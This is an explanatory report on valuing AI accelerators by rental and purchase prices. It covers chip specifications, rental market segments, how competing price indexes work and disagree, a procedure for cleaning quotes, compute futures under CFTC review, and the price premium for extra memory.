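# Using Rental and Resale Prices to Measure the Worth of AI Accelerators

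## What accelerator prices and specifications each measure

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models. The best known are NVIDIA's data-center graphics processors, or GPUs. AMD sells competing GPUs, and Google designs its own line of accelerators, the TPU. Firms that train or run AI models either buy accelerators or rent them by the hour from cloud companies. Old chips keep working after new ones come out, so large fleets usually contain several generations. Comparing two chips, or measuring how much computing power a company or country has, requires some measure of what one chip is worth relative to another.

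The usual measure of an accelerator's worth is its datasheet specifications, above all peak arithmetic speed, but prices offer another. Datasheet figures describe what the hardware could do under ideal conditions, while prices reflect what customers expect to get out of it, including things the datasheet omits. The two measures can differ widely. AMD's MI300X has more than twice the memory of NVIDIA's H100 and a higher peak speed, yet it rents for much less than comparable NVIDIA parts, according to *AMD Instinct MI300X*, a profile by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. The profile describes software as the chip's historical weakness.

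### Arithmetic and memory

Most of the work in a neural network is multiplying and summing large grids of numbers. NVIDIA builds its GPUs around circuits called Tensor Cores, which multiply small grids and add up the results in a single instruction. A Blackwell Ultra chip has 640 of them. Each multiplication or addition counts as one floating-point operation (FLOP). Peak FLOP/s is the most operations per second that a chip can perform in a stated number format with every circuit constantly busy. Real work always falls short of this peak. The format sets how many bits each number uses. BF16 and FP16 use 16 bits, FP8 uses eight and FP4 uses four. Chips generally run faster on shorter numbers, but these are less precise.

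An accelerator reads a trained model's billions of parameters from fast memory attached to it. Memory capacity, in gigabytes, limits the size of the model and working data that the chip can hold. Memory bandwidth, in terabytes per second, is the rate at which the chip can read that memory.

Which of these limits a job depends on how much arithmetic the chip does with each number it reads. A model with 30 billion parameters in a 16-bit format fills 60 GB. To generate one token (a word or a piece of one) for one user, the chip reads every parameter once and does about two operations with each. The H100 reads 3.35 TB per second by NVIDIA's figures, so the reading takes about 18 milliseconds, while the 60 billion operations take about 0.06 milliseconds at peak speed. The arithmetic circuits are therefore idle more than 99% of the time, and doubling the chip's FLOP/s would not generate the text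 any faster. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, which shortens both times, but reading still limits the speed.

A provider can improve on this by serving many users in one batch, since the chip then reads each parameter once and uses it for all of them. On the H100, the arithmetic would take as long as reading the parameters at roughly 300 users. But the chip also has to store and read intermediate results for the text so far in each conversation. With the 60 GB model loaded, an H100 has 20 GB left for conversations. An H200, which has 141 GB of memory and the same arithmetic speed, has 81 GB left, so it can run larger batches and generate more text per second in total.

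Training works on text that already exists, so the chip can process thousands of tokens at once instead of waiting for each token before it starts the next. Because it uses each parameter it reads for thousands of tokens, the bottleneck becomes arithmetic (or, in big clusters, sometimes the links between chips). Reading a user's long prompt is similar in this respect. In *Agora*, a proposal for billing GPU customers by what they consume, McDougall, Scott and Sankaralingam (2026) ran eight language models on one server with eight B200 chips, at a range of batch sizes and text lengths. They found that consumption of a single resource varied by up to 45 times across these workloads.

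### Specifications on one basis

Makers' datasheets often list a speed that applies only to "sparse" models, in which some parameters are set to zero. NVIDIA (2021) explains in its A100 datasheet that this can be done without hurting accuracy, and that the Tensor Cores can then run up to twice as fast. For models without these zeros, the dense figure applies, which is half as high. The A100 datasheet lists both figures, but the H100 datasheet lists only the sparse one, with a footnote saying that the dense figure is half of it. Comparing the A100's dense 312 with the H100's sparse 1,979 gives a sixfold improvement, while the like-for-like improvement is a little over threefold.

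Specifications for newer chips still mix sparse and dense figures. NVIDIA's page for eight-chip HGX boards lists 36 petaFLOP/s (36 quadrillion operations per second) in BF16 for the B300 and 32 for Rubin, its newest generation. Rubin looks slower only because the B300 figure is sparse and the Rubin figure is dense. The dense figures are 18 petaFLOP/s for the B300 and 32 for Rubin.

The table gives dense figures for 16-bit arithmetic, in trillions of operations per second (TFLOP/s). The A100, H100 and H200 rows come from NVIDIA's pages, and the MI300X row comes from AMD. The B200's memory figures are one eighth of NVIDIA's totals for its eight-chip DGX B200 server. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* matches the makers' figures for the five chips it also covers, from the H100 onward. It also supplies a more precise figure for the B300's memory capacity, which NVIDIA rounds to 2.1 TB for eight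 chips. The last column divides peak speed by bandwidth, which gives the number of operations the chip could perform in the time it takes to read one byte.

| Accelerator | Peak TFLOP/s (16-bit, dense) | Memory capacity (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Operations per byte read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 80GB SXM | 312 | 80 | 2.04 | 153 |
| H100 SXM | 989 | 80 | 3.35 | 295 |
| H200 SXM | 989 | 141 | 4.8 | 206 |
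| B200 | 2,250 | 180 | 8.0 | 281 |
| B300 | 2,250 | 268 | 8.0 | 281 |
| H20 | 148 | 96 | 4.0 | 37 |
| MI300X | 1,307 | 192 | 5.3 | 247 |

The B300 and H20 rows are less certain than they look. The B300 capacity is what servers offer, but the chip itself has a maximum of 288 GB, and the datasheet for NVIDIA's DGX B300 server implies a bandwidth of 7.75 TB/s per chip rather than 8. The H20, which NVIDIA designed for China within the limits of US export controls, is harder to document. A would-be buyer posting as 12150073 in *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?* could find no official datasheet and was referred to the sales team. The H20 figures here come from *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024*, on the news site TweakTown. "SXM" marks the modules that plug into server boards. The H100 also comes as a plug-in card with about three quarters of the peak speed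 and a bandwidth of only 2 TB/s, so a price for an "H100" could refer to either product.

The H100 and H200 are useful to compare because they differ almost only in memory. Both contain the same logic die, as the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, points out. NVIDIA advertises the H200 as 1.9 times as fast as the H100 at generating text with Llama 2 70B, an open language model, although its memory bandwidth is only 1.4 times as high. Much of the remaining speedup comes from batch size, since the H200 handled batches of 32 in that test and the H100 batches of eight. NVIDIA sells both chips and chose the test settings, but the direction of the result is consistent with the arithmetic above.

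The H20 is the extreme case, with 15% of the H100's peak speed but 19% more bandwidth. *Ban the H20*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, reports that the H20 produces 20% more tokens per second than the H100 in some text generation, almost exactly matching its bandwidth advantage. The H20 would be a poor substitute for the H100 in training. The H200 has 6.7 times the H20's dense compute performance. *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China*, from the semiconductor analysis firm TechInsights, gives a ratio of 13 because it compares a sparse figure for the H200 with a dense one for the H20.

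Even when accelerators are compared on the same basis, speed in a single number format leaves a lot out. The B200 and B300 are equally fast in 16-bit arithmetic, but the B300 is 1.5 times as fast in dense FP4, a format that suits text generation, and far slower in the 64-bit arithmetic that scientific simulations use.

### Why a price can reveal worth

Suppose various owners have 100 H100s to rent out for the next hour, and 130 customers each want one. If the customers are ranked by how much the hour would earn or save them, the hundredth values it at $2.60 and the next at $2.50. At a rent between those figures, every chip is rented. A higher rent would leave chips idle, and a lower one would attract more customers than there are chips. The customer at the top of the list might value the hour at $20 but still pays about $2.60. In a competitive market, the rent therefore equals what the marginal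 renter (the one who only just finds renting worthwhile) expects to gain from one more hour, rather than the average or total gain.

If a B200 does twice as much of a customer's work per hour as an H100 but rents for only 1.5 times as much, the customer will switch to the B200. Such switching raises the B200's rent and lowers the H100's until customers who could use either have no reason to move. The price ratio, which is one chip's price divided by that of a reference chip in the same market, on the same terms and date, then equals the ratio of the two chips' usefulness to those customers. It reflects differences in memory if they mostly generate text and differences in arithmetic speed if they mostly train models, so it can change with the mix of work even when the hardware stays the same.

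Researchers more often use prices to convert a budget into an amount of computation. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, do this using hardware price performance, which they define as the number of operations a dollar buys. This approach treats operations as what is valuable and price only as their cost. If peak FLOP/s captured everything buyers cared about, competition would drive all chips on the market to the same number of operations per dollar. If chips persistently differ on this measure, buyers are paying for something else, or something is impeding competition.

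The argument depends on conditions that may not hold. First, there must be many buyers and sellers, none big enough to set terms alone. McDougall and colleagues note that the leading AI labs, and others with long training runs, negotiate their capacity deal by deal, so public hourly rates mainly reflect what smaller and more flexible customers pay. Second, the terms must be comparable. On November 17, 2026, Spheron, a GPU cloud, listed the H100 at $2.65 an hour on demand and $2.20 on spot terms, which let the provider take back the capacity at short notice. The spot price was 17% lower for the same chip, and making such quotes comparable takes separate work. Finally, chips must move freely between countries. Traders normally close the gap when a chip is scarce in one country and cheaper in another, but export controls can keep it open, and then a local price reflects local scarcity as much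 as the chip's usefulness.

Rent also covers more than the chip. NVIDIA's DGX B200 server contains eight accelerators, two Intel processors, 2 TB of system memory, storage and network cards, and it comes with management software and three years of support. It draws up to 14.3 kW, or about 1.8 kW per accelerator, which at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour costs 18 cents an hour before cooling. Some of these costs continue when the chip is idle. The billing scheme from McDougall and colleagues assigns a quarter of the hourly rate to occupancy alone, though they chose that share rather than measuring it.

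Costs that two chips share pull their price ratio toward one. If two chips rent for $2 and $4, and 50 cents of each rate pays for the same things besides the chip, the ratio is 2.0 for the full rates but 2.3 for the chips alone. What the rent covers besides the chip can also differ. The B300 board has twice the network bandwidth of the B200 board, so only part of the difference in their rents pays for the better chip.

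### Rent and purchase price

Rent and purchase price are connected, because anyone can buy a machine and let it out. Consider an owner who buys an accelerator, rents it out for a year and then sells it. The rent has to cover the interest on the money tied up, the fall in the machine's value over the year, and the running costs:

yearly rent ≈ price × (interest rate + expected yearly loss of value) + operating cost

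If rents were well above this level, investors would buy more machines to rent out and rents would fall, while owners would stop buying if rents were below it. This adjustment can't happen faster than buyers can obtain chips and the power to run them, so rents only tend toward this level and can stay above or below it for a year or more.

In round numbers, let an accelerator with its share of the server cost $40,000, with interest at 10%, an expected loss of value of 25% a year and operating costs of $4,000. The yearly rent comes to $40,000 × 0.35 + $4,000 = $18,000. Spread over all 8,760 hours of the year, that is $2.05 an hour. If customers pay for only 80% of the hours, the owner needs $2.57. (That is close to Spheron's rate, but the round numbers aim at that neighborhood, so the match is no evidence for the relation.)

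Suppose buyers learn that a better chip is coming and expect the current one to lose 40% of its value each year. If this year's rent stays at $18,000, the $14,000 left after operating costs supports a price of only $14,000 ÷ 0.50 = $28,000. The purchase price has fallen by 30%, though the chip does the same work as before. Rent therefore measures a chip's current worth more directly than the purchase price, which also depends on a forecast of its future value.

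### Adding unlike chips

Many questions about AI require a measure of total computing power. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, is built around a single stock of computing power that grows with investment. In comparing Huawei with NVIDIA, Epoch AI treats total compute as a matter of performance per chip and the number of chips. Chips of one model can be counted, but adding up different models requires deciding how many of one equal one of another. According to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, supplied over 70% of the computing power of Colossus, the cluster of the AI company xAI, in June 2025. Calculating that share requires a conversion rate between Hopper chips and the cluster's other chips.

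A compute-accounting weight is such an exchange rate: the number by which one chip is multiplied so that different models can be added into one total. With *n* chips of each model and a weight *w* for each,

total = *n*₁*w*₁ + *n*₂*w*₂ + *n*₃*w*₃ + …

If the H100 has a weight of 1, the total is in H100-equivalents, and a chip with a weight of 0.5 counts as half an H100. The weight can come from a specification, a benchmark or a price ratio, and this choice can affect the total more than anything else in the calculation. An H20 has a weight of 0.15 by peak 16-bit speed and 1.19 by memory bandwidth, so 10,000 H20s count as about 1,500 H100-equivalents by the first measure and about 11,900 by the second.

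## Choosing a rental price and making quotes comparable

The hourly price of an H100 or a B200 varies across the rental market. Someone who rents one chip for an afternoon pays a very different rate from a lab that rents tens of thousands for five years. A price ratio between the two chips is useful only if both prices come from the same part of the market.

The type of provider matters too. Hyperscalers are the largest general cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, mainly rent out accelerators. Marketplaces list machines from many owners.

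### Three segments of the market

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, an account of the rental market in early 2026, divides rentals by length. The short-term segment consists of on-demand rentals (which carry no commitment), spot rentals and contracts of less than three months. Much of this capacity is left over from longer contracts, although some providers, such as Runpod and Lambda, specialize in short-term rentals. Short-term customers tend to be small or flexible.

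Contracts of three months to about three years form the middle segment. Smaller AI labs and companies built around AI products mostly sign for one to three years. Customers that are not AI labs also sign one-year contracts, as do large buyers who need more capacity than they have reserved.

The leading AI labs dominate the long-term segment, in which a single customer commits to a large block of capacity for four or five years. These deals, known as offtakes, often cover 50 or 100 megawatts, and 50 megawatts can power about 24,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips. The lab usually has a say in the design of the cluster. The provider can use the signed contract to borrow money for the hardware, which is one reason to accept a lower rate.

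*Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what data-center companies earn per megawatt, which is lower on longer contracts. CoreWeave's contracts of three to six months bring in about $40 million per megawatt per year, or roughly $9.50 per chip-hour at 480 chips per megawatt, the density in SemiAnalysis' example. IREN, another neocloud, gets over $20 million on recent three-year contracts (roughly $4.75 or more per chip-hour), and five-year contracts at several companies pay $9.7 million to $18.7 million (roughly $2.30 to $4.45). The conversion is crude because the contracts cover different hardware and do not all count megawatts the same way. Some of the difference in price may also come from when each contract was signed.

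Discounts for commitment are common but not guaranteed. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that some long contracts cost more than on-demand rental because companies desperate for future capacity paid extra to secure it.

Posted on-demand rates are the easiest prices to find, but they stay flat for long stretches and then change suddenly. According to SemiAnalysis, a provider typically sets a rate and keeps it there while utilization (the share of its chips in use) changes from day to day. It cuts the rate if too many chips sit idle, and raises it if all of them are in use and it expects them to stay in use at the higher price.

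Suppose a provider with 1,000 H100s charges $2.50 an hour for each, and customers want 700 of them in June, 950 in August and 1,300 in October. The provider could keep its posted rate at $2.50 the whole time, even though the market has gone from slack to shortage. In October, demand for 300 GPUs goes unmet and some of those customers would pay more, so the posted rate no longer equals what an extra hour is worth to the marginal renter. Something like this happened in early 2026, when on-demand capacity sold out for every type of GPU and customers who had some refused to give it up.

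### The one-year contract and its rivals

SemiAnalysis considers the one-year contract the most sensitive indicator of a tightening market. Contracts account for most of the rental market by value, and their prices are negotiated, so they can change while posted rates stay the same. Customers outside the big labs also compete with the labs' overflow demand in the one-year segment. An index based on a single contract length is easier to interpret than one that mixes lengths.

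SemiAnalysis' own data supports the argument. The company surveys more than 100 buyers, sellers and providers each month and publishes the 25th-to-75th percentile range of prices. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the midpoint of its one-year H100 range rose 38%, from $1.70 to $2.35. Over the same period, its composite index, which relies heavily on prices collected from providers' feeds, slipped from $2.84 to $2.80, according to the history published with SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. Someone following only the composite would have missed the shortage. A fixed discount can't convert one price into the other either, because the one-year midpoint was 40% below the composite in October and 16% below it in March.

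The one-year price also has weaknesses. The survey is monthly and its ranges are wide, such as $2.00 to $2.70 in March. SemiAnalysis checks the answers against transactions, including a few that it arranges itself, but outsiders can't repeat the exercise. Only the H100 series is free, which is little help to someone who needs a ratio between two chips.

Another problem is that a one-year rate includes a forecast, because it averages expected rents over the coming year. Suppose customers expect H100 rents to fall steadily by 20% over the year and B200 rents by 10%. The average expected rent is then about 90% of today's for the H100 and 95% for the B200. The ratio of B200 to H100 rents would be almost 6% higher using one-year contracts than using today's rents, even if everyone agreed on what each chip can do today.

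Transaction data avoids the survey problem because it records what customers paid, and it can be updated daily. Spot prices also respond quickly because providers use them to fill idle machines. But both mostly describe short-term rentals, and spot customers accept interruptions that many others could not tolerate.

Short-term prices do not always lag. According to 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, a Chinese news brief based on Silicon Data figures, B200 spot rents rose 28% between May and November 2026. Twelve-month contracts rose 22% and 24-month contracts 14%. One would expect shorter terms to rise more if customers thought the high rents would not last. The flat H100 composite of early 2026 is harder to explain. SemiAnalysis chooses inputs whose prices have tended to move with the market rather than static list prices, but it also warns that publicly posted prices often change only after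 contract prices have.

One-year contract prices are best for comparing two chips if the same survey covers both. Prices from completed short-term rentals are next best. Posted rates still give a useful ratio when they come from the same provider on the same day, though a provider that seldom updates its prices may have changed one chip's rate and not the other's.

### How the indexes work

A rental index combines many prices for one chip into a single figure. The main indexes differ in what they count as a price and whose prices they include.

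SemiAnalysis publishes its composite hourly for the A100, H100 and B200. It uses at most one price per provider each hour from hyperscalers, neoclouds, marketplaces and resellers, and gives hyperscalers more weight. It rejects implausible jumps and, if a source misses an hour, reuses that source's last price for a limited time. SemiAnalysis also blends its contract surveys into the composite for the H100 only, so price ratios between the H100 and the other chips can be misleading. If the surveys lower the H100 figure by 10% and nothing similar lowers the B200 figure, the ratio of the B200's price to the H100's will be 11% too high.

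Ornn, which also provides compute prices, uses completed rentals and weights them by volume. A provider that rents out 10,000 chips therefore counts for far more than one that rents out 100, and a listing that nobody takes does not count.

Silicon Data's main series cover rentals outside the hyperscalers. Silicon Data (2025) says it launched its H100 index in May 2025 with 3.5 million price points from various rental platforms, which it adjusts to a standard configuration. The product list on the page for its *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* includes neocloud and hyperscaler versions of the H100 and A100 indexes. Separate series are much more useful than a blend because users can compare chips using prices from the same type of provider.

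The newest entrant is Platts, the commodity-pricing arm of S&P Global, which started publishing daily US assessments on December 1, 2026. They cover the SXM versions of the H100, H200, B200 and B300, with separate on-demand and interruptible prices for each (吳, 2026, *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*). Platts quotes each price both per GPU-hour and per million output tokens, for a total of 16 assessments.

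### Why they disagree

In October 2026, two measures of the H100's hourly rental price differed by 79 cents. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 for an index of completed neocloud rentals and $3.53 for the median of 36 on-demand listings from 34 providers. EconoTimes does not name the index, but the method it describes resembles Ornn's. It also warns against comparing the two prices directly, though they can still help identify which differences between the measures matter.

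Timing matters very little because both readings date from October 16, and the transaction index had moved by only 1.8%, or about 5 cents, over the previous week. Both measures also describe hourly access, so rental length should not matter much unless the completed rentals include interruptible ones.

Provider type probably explains less of the 79-cent gap than one might expect. The transaction index covers only neoclouds, while the listings may include hyperscalers, but the listings figure is a median, so a few high prices have little effect on it. If four of the 36 listings came from hyperscalers and were the most expensive, removing them would move the median down only two places in the ranking. That could account for most of the gap only if prices near the middle were very spread out.

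The remaining factor is the difference between asking prices and paid prices. Some customers negotiate discounts, but even without discounts, the average paid price would tend to be lower because customers tend to choose cheaper providers. Suppose one company rents out 900 chips at $2.50 and another rents out 100 at $4.00. The average weighted by volume is $2.65, while the median of the two listings is $3.25. This effect alone could produce most of the October gap. The gap might be even larger if both figures covered the same chip variant. The transaction index is limited to SXM modules, and if the listings include some of the slower plug-in cards, a median for SXM modules alone would probably be higher than $3.53.

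The differences between B200 quotes are harder to explain. Around the start of December 2026, rental prices on four indexes ranged from $6.62 to $8.92 an hour, a spread of $2.30, or 35% of the lowest price. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports a one-week rise to $9.52 in another measure, as of November 28. If prices moved by a similar percentage between the four readings, that would explain 30 to 40 cents of the spread. The direction of the market was also unclear, as The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply in the same period.

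Contract length is an unlikely explanation for most of the rest. SemiAnalysis has no contract surveys in its B200 composite, and Platts keeps on-demand and interruptible prices separate. (Someone who picked the interruptible price by mistake would, of course, create a large gap.)

Provider type, however, could explain the whole gap. SemiAnalysis reported that customers in early 2026 were competing to pay Amazon $14 an hour for B200 spot capacity. If neoclouds charged $6.62 and hyperscalers $14, an index with a 31% weight on hyperscalers would come to about $8.92. The true weights and prices are not public, so this only shows that a moderate weight on hyperscalers would be enough. The difference between asking and paid prices presumably also contributes. Nobody can calculate the exact share of each cause unless the indexes publish their component prices.

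### The cost of mixing provider types

According to SemiAnalysis, hyperscalers charge more because they mainly serve enterprises, which rarely rent from the newer neoclouds. A bank that already keeps its data with Microsoft may not consider moving it to save a few dollars an hour. The premium pays for other services and convenience, so it is not evidence that the chip is better.

A markup does no harm if it applies equally to both chips. If a provider type charges *m* times the basic rent *p* for every chip, then

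price ratio = (*m* × *p*₁) ÷ (*m* × *p*₂) = *p*₁ ÷ *p*₂

and the markup cancels. If only the first price comes from a hyperscaler, the ratio is too high by a factor of *m*.

Prices for the same chip can differ widely between providers. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026), from the research firm AIMultiple, tracks posted prices across dozens of providers. On November 5, 2026, on-demand listings for the H200 ranged from $2.09 at Beam to $13.78 at Microsoft Azure, a factor of more than six. The November median for the H100 was $3.92, but at Lium, a GPU marketplace, it was $1.79. The table compares the H200 with the H100 in three ways.

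| H200 price | H100 price | Apparent worth of an H200 in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| $4.61 (median) | $3.92 (median) | 1.18 |
| $13.78 (Azure) | $1.79 (Lium) | 7.70 |
| $2.09 (Beam) | $3.92 (median) | 0.53 |

The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, so it can't plausibly be worth half as much or 7.7 times as much. The medians give a reasonable ratio, although they also pool different providers and configurations.

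Mixing on-demand and reserved prices causes a similar error, and even a consistent comparison can give different answers depending on the terms. In Sarı's data for early November, the B300's median price was $9.32 on demand and $5.02 reserved (with a commitment), while the H100's was $3.92 and $3.26. A B300 was therefore worth 2.4 H100s on demand but only 1.5 reserved. AMD's MI300X was worth about the same under both terms, at 0.74 H100s on demand and 0.73 reserved. The reserved medians combine commitments of different lengths and come from a different set of providers, which may explain part of the difference between the B300's two ratios. A shortage of B300s available at short notice may also have contributed.

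### A cleaning procedure

The following steps turn a collection of quotes into a usable price ratio. The order matters because averaging quotes before separating them makes it impossible to correct for their differences.

1. Fix the chip variant. Keep the H100 SXM apart from the plug-in card, and the 80 GB A100 apart from the 40 GB version. Sarı's medians combine such variants. The Shanghai Metals Market avoids this problem by writing the model, memory, instance type, region and billing tier into the name of each index, as its announcement *Launch of SMM GPU Cloud Compute Spot Price Index* (2026) explains.

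2. Fix the provider type. Compare hyperscaler prices with hyperscaler prices and neocloud prices with neocloud prices. Where possible, calculate the ratio within each provider first and then take the median of those ratios. Sarı does this for spot discounts by pairing on-demand and spot prices from the same provider, chip model and month.

3. Fix the term. Those paired prices give a typical spot discount of about 46% for recent GPUs, so spot and on-demand quotes do not belong in one average. For contracts, check the prepayment as well as the length. SemiAnalysis' contract prices assume that customers pay 25% in advance. If the provider credits that money evenly over the term and interest is 10%, prepaying adds a little over 1% to the cost of a one-year contract but about 6% to that of a five-year one.

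4. Fix the region. Electricity costs and local shortages differ, and some customers pay for a legal guarantee about where their data stays. Export controls can separate markets entirely, so a price from China should never go into the same average as one from the United States.

5. Fix the cluster size and count the chips. IONOS, a European provider, charges $3,990 a month for a dedicated H100 or H200 server. With 730 hours in a month, that is $5.47 per GPU-hour if the server has one chip and $0.68 if it has eight. Large clusters are also a different product from single chips, because they need fast links between servers and are harder to find. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half of the providers it asked were completely sold out.

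6. Fix the date. B200 spot rents rose by about 4% a month between May and November 2026, so quotes three months apart could differ by 13% for that reason alone. Use the same day for both chips if possible, and the same week otherwise.

7. Prefer completed transactions to listings. If transactions are available for only one of the chips, use listings for both. Otherwise the gap between asking and paid prices will distort the ratio in the same way as a hyperscaler markup.

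8. Drop stale and unavailable listings. A price is no use if nobody can rent at it. In Sarı's November 5 data, only 30% of H100 listings, 15% of B200 listings and 10% of B300 listings had confirmed availability. For most MI300X listings the stock status was unknown, so a missing confirmation does not prove that a chip was sold out. It's worth calculating the ratio with and without the unconfirmed listings.

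9. Report a range. If clean on-demand prices give 2.4 and clean reserved prices give 1.5, then the result is 1.5 to 2.4, with an explanation of what each end represents. The average, 1.95, describes neither market.

Several of these steps can be automated. *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026), from the index company CF Benchmarks, sets out detailed rules for a possible neocloud index. It is a draft that the company's oversight body had not approved. The index would use only on-demand prices for the H100 SXM, converted to a single-GPU basis, from 15 providers and no hyperscalers. It would remove duplicate listings and any quote not retrieved in the past 24 hours. A provider would be temporarily excluded if its average price changed by more than 33% from its last accepted value or was more than 60% away from the median provider's. No provider could have more than 25% of the weight when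 the cap is applied, and the index would repeat its previous value if fewer than five providers remained.

These rules catch errors well but could also exclude real price changes. Suppose every provider charges $2.50 and one raises its rate by 40%, to $3.50. The index drops that provider until the median of the others reaches about $2.69, which brings $3.50 within 30% of the median. Since providers tend to change their rates rarely and by large amounts, the first to respond to a shortage might not affect the index. The 24-hour limit also has a gap, because it applies to when CF Benchmarks last retrieved a price, not when the provider last reconsidered it. A rate that has been out of date for a year still passes if the provider's system returns it every hour.

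### Are the prices good enough to settle contracts?

Futures let a company fix a price in advance. Cash-settled futures are a demanding test of a price index because they pay out according to the index instead of delivering the goods. On August 11, 2026, CME Group, which owns the New York Mercantile Exchange (NYMEX), announced futures based on Silicon Data's H100 and B200 indexes. According to CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026), each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, about a month's use of one chip, and trading was due to start on October 5, pending review by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator.

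The choice of index would affect the payout. An H100 contract is worth about $2,000 at $2.74 an hour and $577 more at $3.53.

In its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), issued on August 19, the CFTC took the preliminary view that the compute market is fragmented and that prices form mainly in "opaque bilateral transactions". It added that compute may not yet be interchangeable, standardized or liquid enough to support a normal futures market. The CFTC's guidance requires a settlement price to be reliable, public and timely, and to come from a liquid market that is hard to manipulate. The CFTC asked whether any existing series of compute prices meets that standard.

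One of its questions was whether a provider could move an index by changing its own posted rate. Under CF Benchmarks' draft, which is not the basis for the NYMEX contracts, a provider with 25% of the weight could raise its price by 32% without triggering the 33% limit. If it started at the average price, the index would rise by 8%. On a $2.74 index, that is 22 cents an hour, or $160 per contract. If the provider's chips were already sold out, the higher rate would cost it almost nothing. An index of completed rentals is harder to move this way because someone has to pay the higher price, though a few trades might be enough in a thin market.

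The CFTC also asked about participants who can influence the reference price while having other interests in the market. Silicon Data's chief executive, Carmen Li, also runs a GPU marketplace, as Li mentions in WEKA's *What It Actually Costs to Run Intelligence at Scale*. CME Group (2026) describes Silicon Data as backed by the trading firm DRW. Both facts make independent checks of the index more important, though neither is evidence of manipulation.

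Even an index that nobody manipulates may be a poor hedge. Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* points out that the hedge can fail if the index doesn't follow the price of the capacity that a customer uses. For example, a company that rents from Azure but hedges with an index of neocloud rents could see its bill rise while the index falls, and would lose money on both the rental and the hedge.

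The launch was planned for 15 days before the comment period closed on October 20. The request sought information and proposed no new rules, as Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Great Question. Let’s Break It Down* (2026) notes. US exchanges can also certify that a new contract meets the requirements instead of asking the CFTC to approve it. A listing would therefore not show that the CFTC had found the index reliable.

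Comparing chips requires a less accurate price index than settling futures does. If an index is 10% too high for both the H100 and the B200, every futures contract based on it pays the wrong amount, but the price ratio is still correct. But an error that affects only one chip distorts the ratio. Private deals may well cause such errors, since the largest buyers concentrate on the newest hardware and their prices rarely become public.

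## Measuring what buyers pay for extra memory

A new accelerator usually has more arithmetic speed, memory and bandwidth than its predecessor, so a price ratio between two generations cannot show what any single improvement is worth. The simplest way to isolate the value of memory is to compare the prices of two chips with the same arithmetic speed, using the same index and date. The memory premium is the part of the price difference due to memory capacity or bandwidth. If the chips are otherwise identical and equally easy to find, the premium is the whole difference.

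### Three matched pairs

NVIDIA has sold at least three pairs that come close: the H100 and H200, the B200 and B300, and the two versions of the A100. The first A100 had 40 GB of memory and 1.56 TB/s of bandwidth, and the later version had 80 GB and 2.04 TB/s.

*AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) gives Ornn's prices for September 7, 2026 as $3.28 an hour for the H100 and $4.56 for the H200. EconoTimes gives $9.52 for the B200 and $10.85 for the B300 on November 28, from an index it does not name. For each pair, the table divides the price of the chip with more memory by the price of the other.

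| Pair | Peak speed (16-bit) | Memory capacity | Memory bandwidth | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 / H100 | 1.00 | 1.76 | 1.43 | 1.39 |
| B300 / B200 | 1.00 | 1.49 | 1.00 | 1.14 |
| A100 80GB / A100 40GB | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.31 | no matched quote |

The A100 row has no price because trackers tend to combine prices for the two memory versions. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices*, which covers more than 35 providers, separates A100s by how they plug into the server, not by memory.

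The B300 has more memory than the B200 and the same bandwidth, but it also has faster FP4 arithmetic and networking. Customers who generate text in FP4 would therefore pay extra for a B300 even if it had no more memory. If the two chips are equally scarce, the 14% premium is best read as an upper limit on what they pay for the extra capacity.

Buyers may not be paying the B300's premium over the B200 for its extra memory alone. In the week to November 28, the B200's price rose 4.7% while the B300's fell 5.7%. These changes imply that the premium had been 27% a week earlier. The hardware did not change that week. EconoTimes suggests that customers may have expected the supply of B300s to improve.

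### The H200 premium

More price data exists for the H100 and H200 than for the other pairs, and the premiums vary widely. CCIR's *Reference Rates for GPU Compute Markets* (2026) sorts providers into three tiers by the quality of the whole deployment, including the network and the host machines. CCIR is not well known, and its 25 contributing operators average only about eight per tier. GMI Cloud, a provider, publishes its own rates for both chips. The last column shows the price difference divided by the H200's extra 61 GB.

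| Prices | H100 | H200 | Price ratio | Cents per extra GB-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCIR tier 1, April 26 | $6.52 | $7.11 | 1.09 | 1.0 |
| CCIR tier 2, April 26 | $3.59 | $4.79 | 1.33 | 2.0 |
| CCIR tier 3, April 26 | $2.69 | $3.44 | 1.28 | 1.2 |
| GMI Cloud, 2026 | $2.00 | $2.60 | 1.30 | 1.0 |
| Ornn, September 7 | $3.28 | $4.56 | 1.39 | 2.1 |
| EconoTimes, November 28 | $2.95 | $6.88 | 2.33 | 6.4 |

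Most of the premiums are around 30% to 40%, less than the increase in either capacity or bandwidth. That is what one would expect if customers also pay for arithmetic speed, which is the same for both chips.

The 9% premium in CCIR's top tier is harder to explain. Expensive providers bundle extra services with a chip, which would lower the percentage premium but not the dollar difference, and the dollar difference is also smaller in the top tier than in the other two. Perhaps top-tier customers care less about which chip they rent, or the providers had not updated one of the two rates.

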